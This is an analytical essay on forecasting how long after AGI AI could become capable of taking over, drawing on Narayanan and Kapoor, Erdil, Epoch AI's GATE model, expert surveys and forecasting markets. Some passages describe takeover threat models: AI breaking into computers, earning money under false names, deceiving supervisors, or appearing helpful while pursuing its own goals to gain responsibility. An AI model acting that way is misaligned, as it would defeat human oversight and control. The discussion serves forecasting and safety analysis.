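These figures are almost certainly much too low for late 2026. Agents that work alone for hours were rare in 2024, but OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks unaided, and Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in early 2026. Neither development shows the share of work that ordinary organisations have handed over to agents, because revenue shows what customers pay for and OpenAI's success rates are its own reports on agents it builds. The gap in the table may have narrowed a great deal, or heavy use may still be concentrated in software and AI research.

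### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* also contains a more fundamental objection to forecasts of takeover. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, Narayanan and Kapoor break intelligence down into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. An AI that could run a bank better than its directors has no power over the bank until it controls the accounts. The Ezra Klein Show named its October interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), after this distinction.

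In these terms, takeover capability is a kind of power, because it depends on what AI systems control as well as how good they are at research or strategy. Adding a technical lag to an AGI date gives only the date when AI would be skilled enough. If AI gains power only when people deploy it, it can take over only once it has the skills and people have given it enough control. The date when people give it that control depends on contracts, laws and elections, so nobody can calculate it from the date when AI becomes skilled enough.

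Narayanan and Kapoor decline to forecast when AI could take over. When *AI 2027* asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they said that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who see AI as impending superintelligence. They think people can still choose between very different futures.

The distinction is a good reason not to treat the lag as purely technical. People can still forecast it, just as they forecast elections, which also depend on human choices. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will have the skills for a takeover by 2032 and a 40% chance that it will have enough control by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 28%. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The forecaster can also include some probability that people never give AI enough control.

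A more serious problem is that AI systems might take control that nobody meant to give them. They could break into computers, earn money under false names or deceive the people who supervise them. Karnofsky's argument relies on possibilities like these. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control even of AI with the wrong goals, and they say this doesn't seem particularly hard. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

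Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader could consistently accept one without the other. The history of electrification supports the economic argument, that organisations take decades to get the benefits of a new technology. It isn't evidence that people can control a system that is trying to evade them, because electrification involved no such system. A long takeover lag therefore needs the safety argument as well, or at least a reason why AI systems couldn't get enough power from the limited control they already have.

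### Adoption inside the AI industry

AI may be able to take over even if parts of the economy have not adopted it. If AI systems ran the AI companies, the chip makers and parts of governments and armies, it might not matter that hospitals and law firms still worked the old way.

Cotra's estimate that slow adoption would add a couple of years at most applies only to the AI industry. In Planned Obsolescence, she points out that the industry is lightly regulated, doesn't mainly serve consumers and is open to new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier is slow, an AI company can try to do the supplier's work itself. If the necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already be running much of the supply chain, so replacing them with better ones should be quick.

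*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 post from the American think tank FAI, predicted the same for the leading AI companies. It expected their effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of them AI.

Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI companies may already be very different from other companies. A tenfold gain requires AI to do 90% of the work, by the same formula that limits an ordinary software engineer to a 1.5-fold gain. Either her estimate is much too high, or AI researchers have handed over far more of their work than Narayanan thinks programmers can. METR found that AI had not yet carried out major training tasks on its own, which suggests that her figure is at least somewhat high. But even the twofold pace that METR measured is hard to reconcile with an industry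 that needs decades to benefit from AI.

Her argument works best for software research and chip design. It is weaker for chip factories, where much of the knowledge is unwritten, as Lee argued. Governments may be the slowest to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. Two years looks reasonable if a takeover requires only AI companies, data centres and a few chip plants, but too short if it requires AI to control government systems.

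### Competition and early delegation

Organisations might also hand over control before they are ready. A company that lets AI make decisions faster could take its rivals' customers, and an army that does so could win a battle. Their rivals would then have to follow, whatever they thought of the risk.

Narayanan replies that companies that delegate too early suffer for it. Many that rushed to automate their processes with agents are now recognising the limits, the costs and the legal liability, for example when an agent deletes important data. He thinks that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks.

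This correction works when failures are visible and the organisation that delegated bears the consequences. It would fail with an AI that did excellent work while pursuing its own goals, because its employer would see only good results and give it more responsibility. Legal liability is also a weak restraint on armies, which may worry more about losing to an enemy.

Narayanan wants laws and politics, not just markets, to prevent a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people. He thinks such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI had the right goals, and he admits that preventing it will be hard. Narayanan and Kapoor call their whole position "as much a prescription as a prediction", so a forecaster has to estimate how likely people are to follow the prescription. Using their estimate of decades without adjusting it assumes that people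 will.

### The evidence of 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab and took seriously the companies racing towards it. He still didn't expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence or put everyone out of work. He sees self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another.

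He notes that "self-improvement" could mean a program that automatically tries small changes to a model's design, or a full replacement for hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects it to help most with qualities a program can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He allows for a few exceptions, such as Paul Erdős's mathematical problems. AI has since solved much more famous problems, which makes the claim about creativity harder to defend, although proofs, like speed and efficiency, can be checked.

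Narayanan and his colleagues have tested the claim on AI research. They gave agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers had addressed in a paper not yet released. The agents couldn't copy the answer, and the researchers, who had thought about the problem for months, could judge the agents' work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The result is compatible with METR's, published five days earlier, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to write a good paper alone. It still suggests that full automation needs abilities that benchmarks don't measure, though the agents tested were soon out of date.

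Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, STABL, which will repeat these tests with newer models. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI diffuses. Fast progress in the lab has therefore not changed their minds about the lag, and by their own argument it shouldn't. Evidence against their view would have to be organisations reorganising around AI within a few years, or AI systems gaining power before organisations have reorganised.

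In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that they agreed with the *AI 2027* team in many areas and that the two groups were working on a joint statement. They considered agreement on policy more important than agreement on forecasts. Kokotajlo has conceded that his 2021 essay about 2026, which was remarkably accurate on the technology, was mostly wrong about its effects on society. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the later stages are harder to predict, although it doesn't show that those stages are always slow.

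Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who gives weight to both short and long lags should therefore treat them as separate possibilities rather than average them. Lags of 2 and 30 years average 16, which neither side expects. If AGI arrives in 2030, a single 16-year lag gives no chance of takeover capability by 2035, while an even chance of each lag gives 50%.

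## Erdil's case for automating the whole economy first

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, also expects a long wait, but not because organisations are slow to change. He thinks AI progress itself depends on chips, data, real-world experience and the many industries that supply them, so AI research can't advance far while the rest of the economy stays as it is. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects enormous effects eventually. Once AI has automated most jobs, he thinks the economy could grow ten times as fast as today, or faster.

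In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil put his median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it taking less than ten. He gave only about a 10% chance to a "software-only singularity" within the decade. By this he meant that algorithms improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months, while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. This is close to what Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

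### Whether AI research comes first

Forecasts of a short lag usually assume that AI will automate AI research well before most other work. Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six require nothing but abstract reasoning. The others include preparing tissue samples, running laboratory equipment and directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could also do most ordinary jobs, so they expect AI to replace a large share of the general workforce before it fully replaces researchers.

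Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Erdil argues more convincingly that real research in his own field is full of messy details that people overlook when they picture it as writing code and thinking about results. Agents failed to write an acceptable paper for Kapoor and colleagues, which supports his argument. He and Barnett also argued in 2025 that automating parts of research had never dramatically accelerated it, but METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic has weakened that argument.

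Their other argument is that automating ordinary work is worth far more than automating research. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute about half of that to investment in more equipment and buildings and only about 0.4 points to research and development. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They may well be right about the value, but that doesn't determine which work AI automates first. An AI company wants better models, so it will automate its own research even if research is a small part of the economy. A takeover also depends on what AI can do, not on where most of its revenue comes from.

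In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI, Besiroglu compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also had to change, and each change made the others more valuable. Erdil and Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so the view that broad automation matters most also suited their business.

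### Speeding up one input tenfold

Erdil's argument depends on inputs being complements. His example is an army with excellent generals and only 100 soldiers. Better generals would help it a little, but more soldiers would help much more.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI progress depends equally on four inputs: thinking, computing power, real-world data, and the physical work of building and supplying everything. Let a, b, c and d be the amount of each compared with today. A standard formula for combining them is

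output = (¼a^ρ + ¼b^ρ + ¼c^ρ + ¼d^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett cite the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43.

| Inputs multiplied by ten | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 1.5 times |
| Thinking and computing power | 2.4 times |
| Thinking, computing power and data | 4.4 times |
| All four | 10 times |

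Ten times as much thinking raises output by only half, and an unlimited amount would just double it. Output rises most when the last input speeds up, so Erdil expects the large acceleration to come once automation is broad.

The result is sensitive to σ. If σ were 1, ten times the thinking would multiply output by 1.8, and more thinking would always help. Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. The example also holds three inputs fixed, but Davidson points out that better software lets the same chips do more. The inputs that AI research needs come mainly from the chip, energy and construction industries. If automating those industries is enough to speed up progress, as Cotra believes, AI doesn't have to transform hospitals and shops first.

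### Revenue, brains and a date

To turn this view into a date, Erdil asks when AI will generate as much revenue as people now earn from remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which suggests roughly $20 trillion worldwide. He extends the exponential trend in revenue at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and finds that the company's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years.

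He expects growth to slow before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but its growth rate fell tenfold after the dotcom boom. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Seven doublings that would have taken seven years at a steady pace then take about 26. The forecast therefore depends mostly on his judgement of when the slowdown starts. Anthropic's growth had not slowed by early 2026, when its revenue tripled in three months.

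Erdil also compares chips with brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks that require acting over many steps. He infers that the first AI able to do every remote job will need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. If each human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, all human brains together perform about 10^25. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, or 1/2,500 of that.

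Erdil projects that computing power will reach ten times that of all human brains in 20 years, assuming that the trend in chip prices continues and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing. But if computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate, it will match all human brains by about 2033. So the comparison with brains supports a date in the 2040s only if investment slows or AI needs much more computing power than brains do.

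Besiroglu counts missing abilities. Over about ten years, AI mastered games, then language, then abstract reasoning, which is about one major ability every three years. Each took about a thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought AI still lacked several others, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently and fully understanding images and sound. But he saw room for only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in compute before spending on it took up a sizeable share of world output. The count is subjective, though, and the gaps he listed have narrowed quickly since.

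### How GATE represents automation

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model simulates AI spreading through the economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop. The world invests part of its output in chips and research, which increases effective compute. That increase lets AI do a larger share of all tasks and allows more AI workers to run. Output then rises, which pays for more investment.

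GATE ranks every task in the economy by how hard it is to automate. With Epoch AI's default settings, the share of tasks that AI can do rises steadily as effective training compute grows from about 10^30.5 to 10^36.5 operations, at which point AI can do them all. Until then, people do the remaining tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so a shortage of labour on one task holds back the rest a little more than in the example above.

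These settings imply a simple limit. Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, unlimited AI workers do them, and every displaced person moves to the tasks that remain. The economy's effective supply of labour is then

labour compared with no automation = (1 − f)^(−2.54)

Automating 30% of tasks can multiply labour by at most 2.5, automating half by 5.8, and automating 90% by nearly 350. The tasks AI can't yet do limit the whole economy, so each further step of automation matters more than the one before.

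The pace is still very fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year at 50–70%. They also tested three obstacles together: companies don't capture the full value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't switch tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that even conservative settings give the world enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and that most of the gains arrive over roughly ten years.

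GATE gives unrealistic results for the near future. It predicts growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and it implies the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. One reason is that it lets AI do every job without a body, so nobody has to build robots. Epoch AI warns that the outputs depend on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

We can't use GATE to decide whether Erdil or Davidson is right about software, because its assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion in one company's data centres. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in GATE can improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000% in that year. GATE does show that the transition could take about a decade rather than several, even if Erdil is right that AI research can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy.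 That decade comes before full automation, so it is not a lag after AGI.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Erdil and Kokotajlo, who agreed more than he had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that either probability is high enough to justify a serious plan.

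Erdil has changed his mind considerably. In 2025 he gave a software-only singularity about a 10% chance over ten years. He now gives something similar a 10–20% chance over three years. His median date for full automation moved less, from about 2045 to 2040.

Each of the two headline figures multiplies the chance that AI fully automates AI research early enough by the chance that AI then surpasses every human expert before 2029. The figures alone therefore don't show how much of the disagreement is about arrival and how much is about the lag. Kokotajlo says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it might come in 2028 or 2029, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. The table splits his figure into two invented probabilities that fit those statements, then shows what Erdil might believe.

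| | AI research automated early enough | AI surpasses all experts before 2029, given that | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (invented split) | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Erdil, if they differ only on arrival | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Erdil, if they differ only on the lag | 75% | 27% | 20% |
| Erdil, if they differ equally on both | 46% | 43% | 20% |

Erdil says the main difference is how far each of them believes that better AI can keep improving AI with a fixed stock of chips and data, which suggests that they disagree about the lag. But he also argued in 2025 that automating AI research is not much easier than automating remote work in general, which would delay arrival as well. The truth is probably near the last row, with the disagreement more about the lag than about arrival.

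If the lag is measured from AGI instead, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree almost entirely about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo expects AI that surpasses experts at everything within about two years, while Erdil's median for full automation is 14 years away. Erdil doesn't expect a slow period after full automation. In 2025 Patel summarized Erdil and Besiroglu's view as an economy that doubles every year. Shortages of chips, data and factories are the reason Erdil says 2040, so adding more years for them counts them twice.

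Besiroglu's 2025 interview also supports the link between early arrival and a short lag. When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high". Computing power would not have grown much by then, so only rapid progress in software could have produced AGI that early.

The forecasters' predictions for 2027 will provide an early test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. Besiroglu, who is on Erdil's side of the debate, said in 2025 that AI finishing an unfamiliar new game would be a substantial reason to change his mind. If Erdil's prediction comes true, AI will have passed that test, so it would be a mistake to count the result as a victory for the long-lag view.

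### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel's view used to be closer to Erdil's. For a year and a half he argued that AI would remain much less useful than people because it couldn't learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He now thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months. These dates imply a lag of perhaps a year or two between AI of that kind and superintelligence.

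Besides METR's report, AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without those abilities.

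He thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, while an AI company mainly wants to know which method trains a better model. Working through thousands of small ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields could therefore be worth far more in AI research than in mathematics. For example, he believes researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

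In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress he describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and says it can't replace his video editor. But he no longer thinks AI needs to be good at ordinary jobs before it can automate AI research. Automated research could then produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects that progress to give AI the abilities it lacks. Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order.

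Cindy Wu raises a harder objection, which is that someone has to define a metric before anyone can improve it. She argues that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into tests that AI can't cheat on, then finding the data to train for them. Patel answers that several good tests already exist. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to work on many kinds of problems. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

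His answer is only partly convincing. Prediction is easy to score, but it is unclear how valuable a better score is, as with OpenAI's pretraining loss. Learning a new game is closer to learning a job, but a company could train its model on so many games that the test no longer measured general learning.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI that replaces those researchers could do it too.

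This weakens Erdil's claim that data will run short, but it covers public pretraining datasets, not the experience of working in an office or a chip factory. AI could make up for a lack of such experience if it learned as much from a few examples as people do. Kokotajlo expects automated research to solve that problem quickly. Erdil would want evidence that thinking harder about existing data and chips can solve it. Who is right affects the lag more than any revenue trend does. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence either way, because a proof needs no experience of the outside world.

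### Whether takeover has to wait for full automation

AI will probably be capable of taking over before it can automate the whole economy. An AI that can't cut hair or edit a podcast might still be able to break into computers, design weapons or run a military campaign. In his interview with Patel, Christiano described an AI that was trained entirely inside a data centre and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, 13 years before Erdil's median for full automation.

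GATE's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how long before full automation AI might become capable of takeover. Davidson puts the threshold for takeover at 60% or, more probably, 85% of cognitive tasks. If those thresholds apply to GATE's tasks, AI reaches the 85% threshold with about a tenth of the effective compute that full automation requires, and the 60% threshold with between a three-hundredth and a thousandth. AI would pass these thresholds about one to three years before full automation if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or two to six years before if it grows threefold. A median of 2040 for full automation would then mean takeover capability somewhere between 2034 and 2039.

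Broad automation could also bring the takeover date forward by giving AI more control. On Erdil's path, AI does a large part of the world's work before it can do everything, so it might already control banks, factories and power grids by then. But people would also have more warning. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion long before the most dramatic effects, and voters might demand limits on what AI is allowed to run.

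Erdil's army example suggests why the date might be later. If intelligence is of little use without soldiers, factories and supplies, AI that has mastered most cognitive tasks may still be unable to defeat people who control those things. GATE doesn't specify which tasks are hardest to automate. If they include repairing power lines and running chip plants, and a takeover requires AI to do those jobs without people, AI would become capable of taking over at about the same time as full automation.

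## Surveys and forecasting platforms that ask for the lag

Most of the lags discussed so far come from one forecaster's argument or one group's model. Researchers have also asked large groups of people how long AI will take to go from human level to superintelligence.

### Surveys of researchers from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI will at some point be able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents then gave the chance that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

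The 75% depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and 72 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose median for 30 years was 90%. The median was 60% among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 55% among members of the Greek AI association, and 50% among the 29 who replied out of the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only those 29 were leading experts, and that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early.

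Walsh also describes a poll by Oren Etzioni, who asked 193 Fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni asked only about superintelligence, so his poll doesn't give a lag between AGI and superintelligence.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that put similar questions to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 352 replies in 2016, a response rate of 21%. Grace and other colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 replies, and again in October 2023. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, offered respondents $50 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands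 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

These surveys measure the lag from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much stricter milestone than Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, gives the wording of the lag questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some respondents gave the chance of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. Others gave the chance that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence.

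| Survey and end milestone | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Rough median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | 10% | 75% | 12 years |
| Their AGI conference group | 72 | 15% | 90% | 7 years |
| Their most-cited authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| Grace and colleagues, vastly better AI, 2016 | 214 | 10% | 50% | 30 years |
| The same question, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
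| The same question, 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
| Tenfold faster technology, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | 225, 339 and 298 | 20% | 80% | 8 years |

The last column is a rough conversion, made by fitting a curve through each pair of medians and assuming that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. Because each curve is fitted to only two points, the true median could differ from the figure shown by several years.

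The 2016 to 2023 question about vastly better AI defines "vastly better" in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". An AI no more capable than HLMI would therefore qualify if it cost far less, so some of the probability may reflect cheaper AI rather than superintelligence.

Respondents thought a tenfold speed-up in technology was more likely than vastly better AI. This fits Karnofsky's view that huge numbers of human-level systems would be enough to transform research, without superintelligence coming first. A third group judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and their median answer was "about even chance". The curve for the tenfold speed-up gives 39% at five years, so the groups roughly agreed.

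These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The latest took place before AI agents could do long tasks and before METR had measured any acceleration at Anthropic. Its respondents made at least one very large error. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. Nobody can check their lag answers until HLMI exists.

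### The 69 years between 2047 and 2116

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is its combined forecast, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116. This looks like an expected lag of 69 years between AI being able to do every task and AI being able to do every job.

The definitions don't support that reading. Full automation of labor means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Slow adoption can't explain the difference either, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues contradict that instruction when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

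Grace and colleagues got the 69-year lag by comparing forecasts from two groups, 1,714 people asked about HLMI and a different 774 asked about occupations. No respondent stated the lag directly. Its length also depends on which percentile is compared, since the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for occupations, ten years apart.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Difference |
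|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

When asked directly about the lag, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI vastly better than people at all professions would arrive within 30 years of HLMI. Such AI could do every occupation, so this answer is hard to reconcile with a 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation.

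Several differences between the questions could have pushed the later date back. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, part of the gap reflects a real belief that robots will take longer, but we can't tell from the survey how large that part is.

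A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI arriving by fixed years, and their combined forecast was 34 years away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add a third approach in the published version of the paper. They asked respondents how much of the way to human level their own field had come during their career, and extended that pace in a straight line. The median was 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 years for occupations.

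### Metaculus and Manifold

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Anyone can give a forecast and revise it at any time. In late October 2025, the median forecast from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months.

Both Metaculus milestones differ from those in the surveys. A system counts as weak AGI if it can pass a Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam and quickly learn an old Atari game. A superintelligent AI must match or beat the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including physical work and sport, though it may use machines it designs. The lag therefore starts well before AGI in the strict sense and may include time to develop robots.

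Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) asks instead about a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. Its median was 22.4 months in October 2025. The ten-month difference between the two medians could reflect the extra physical abilities in the other question, but it could also arise because different people answered the two questions.

Forecasters have little reason to keep these answers up to date. The site can't score them until superintelligence exists, and the scheduled resolution dates are in 2200 and 2300. The question about weak AGI itself attracts far more attention, with about 1,800 forecasters in July 2026.

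Manifold, where people bet with play money, has had markets on a lag of six months or less. In early 2025, Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* gave a 42% chance that, before 2030, AGI would lead to superintelligence and major disruption within six months, and a 76% chance to "after 2030 or never". These outcomes can't both happen, but their probabilities add up to 118%, so the market had too little trading to be very informative. Another Manifold market measures the lag with monthly polls that ask users whether weak AGI has arrived, without defining AGI. About a third already thought it had when the market opened. That market measures how quickly users come to agree, which could be much slower or faster than the technology advances.

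### Why two medians don't add up to a median date

In July 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding the lag of 32.6 months gives May 2030 for superintelligence. But the site's median for the first general AI, a more demanding milestone than weak AGI, was November 2030, so the estimate illogically puts superintelligence half a year before general AI.

Part of the problem is that the figures come from different people at different times. The addition itself is also wrong. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2050, and the lag is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 30 years. The medians are 2030 and 3 years, which add up to 2033. If the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date, there are nine equally likely outcomes:

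| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2058 |
| AGI in 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 2060 |
| AGI in 2050 | 2051 | 2053 | 2080 |

Only four of the nine totals fall in or before 2033. Their median is 2051, so adding the medians gives a date 18 years too early. Either a late arrival or a long lag is enough to make the total late, whatever the other value is.

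Adding the medians would work if shorter lags always went with earlier arrivals. The three outcomes would then be 2029, 2033 and 2080, with a median of 2033. Anyone who adds medians is assuming a very strong link between the arrival date and the lag, usually without meaning to.

The surveys could provide a little evidence about how strongly the lag is linked to the date HLMI arrives. AI Impacts publishes the anonymous answers, and some respondents answered both the HLMI question and a lag question, so an analyst could check whether people who expect HLMI early also expect a short lag. That would show how the two beliefs correlate across people, but not how any one person thinks the lag depends on the date.

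### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the largest recent panel predicted in April and May 2026 about the arrival of AGI. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

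These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Taken at face value, the experts' figures give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their overall median falls in the late 2050s. The institute does not report a lag from AGI to superintelligence. Adding the 32.6 months from Metaculus would be a mistake, because that lag starts from a much less demanding milestone.

METR (2025) and the same institute came closer to asking for the lag in a small pilot. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. This question separates the lag from the arrival date and specifies a measurable acceleration. But eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion. The question also covers only early arrivals, and a threefold acceleration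 is well short of superintelligence.

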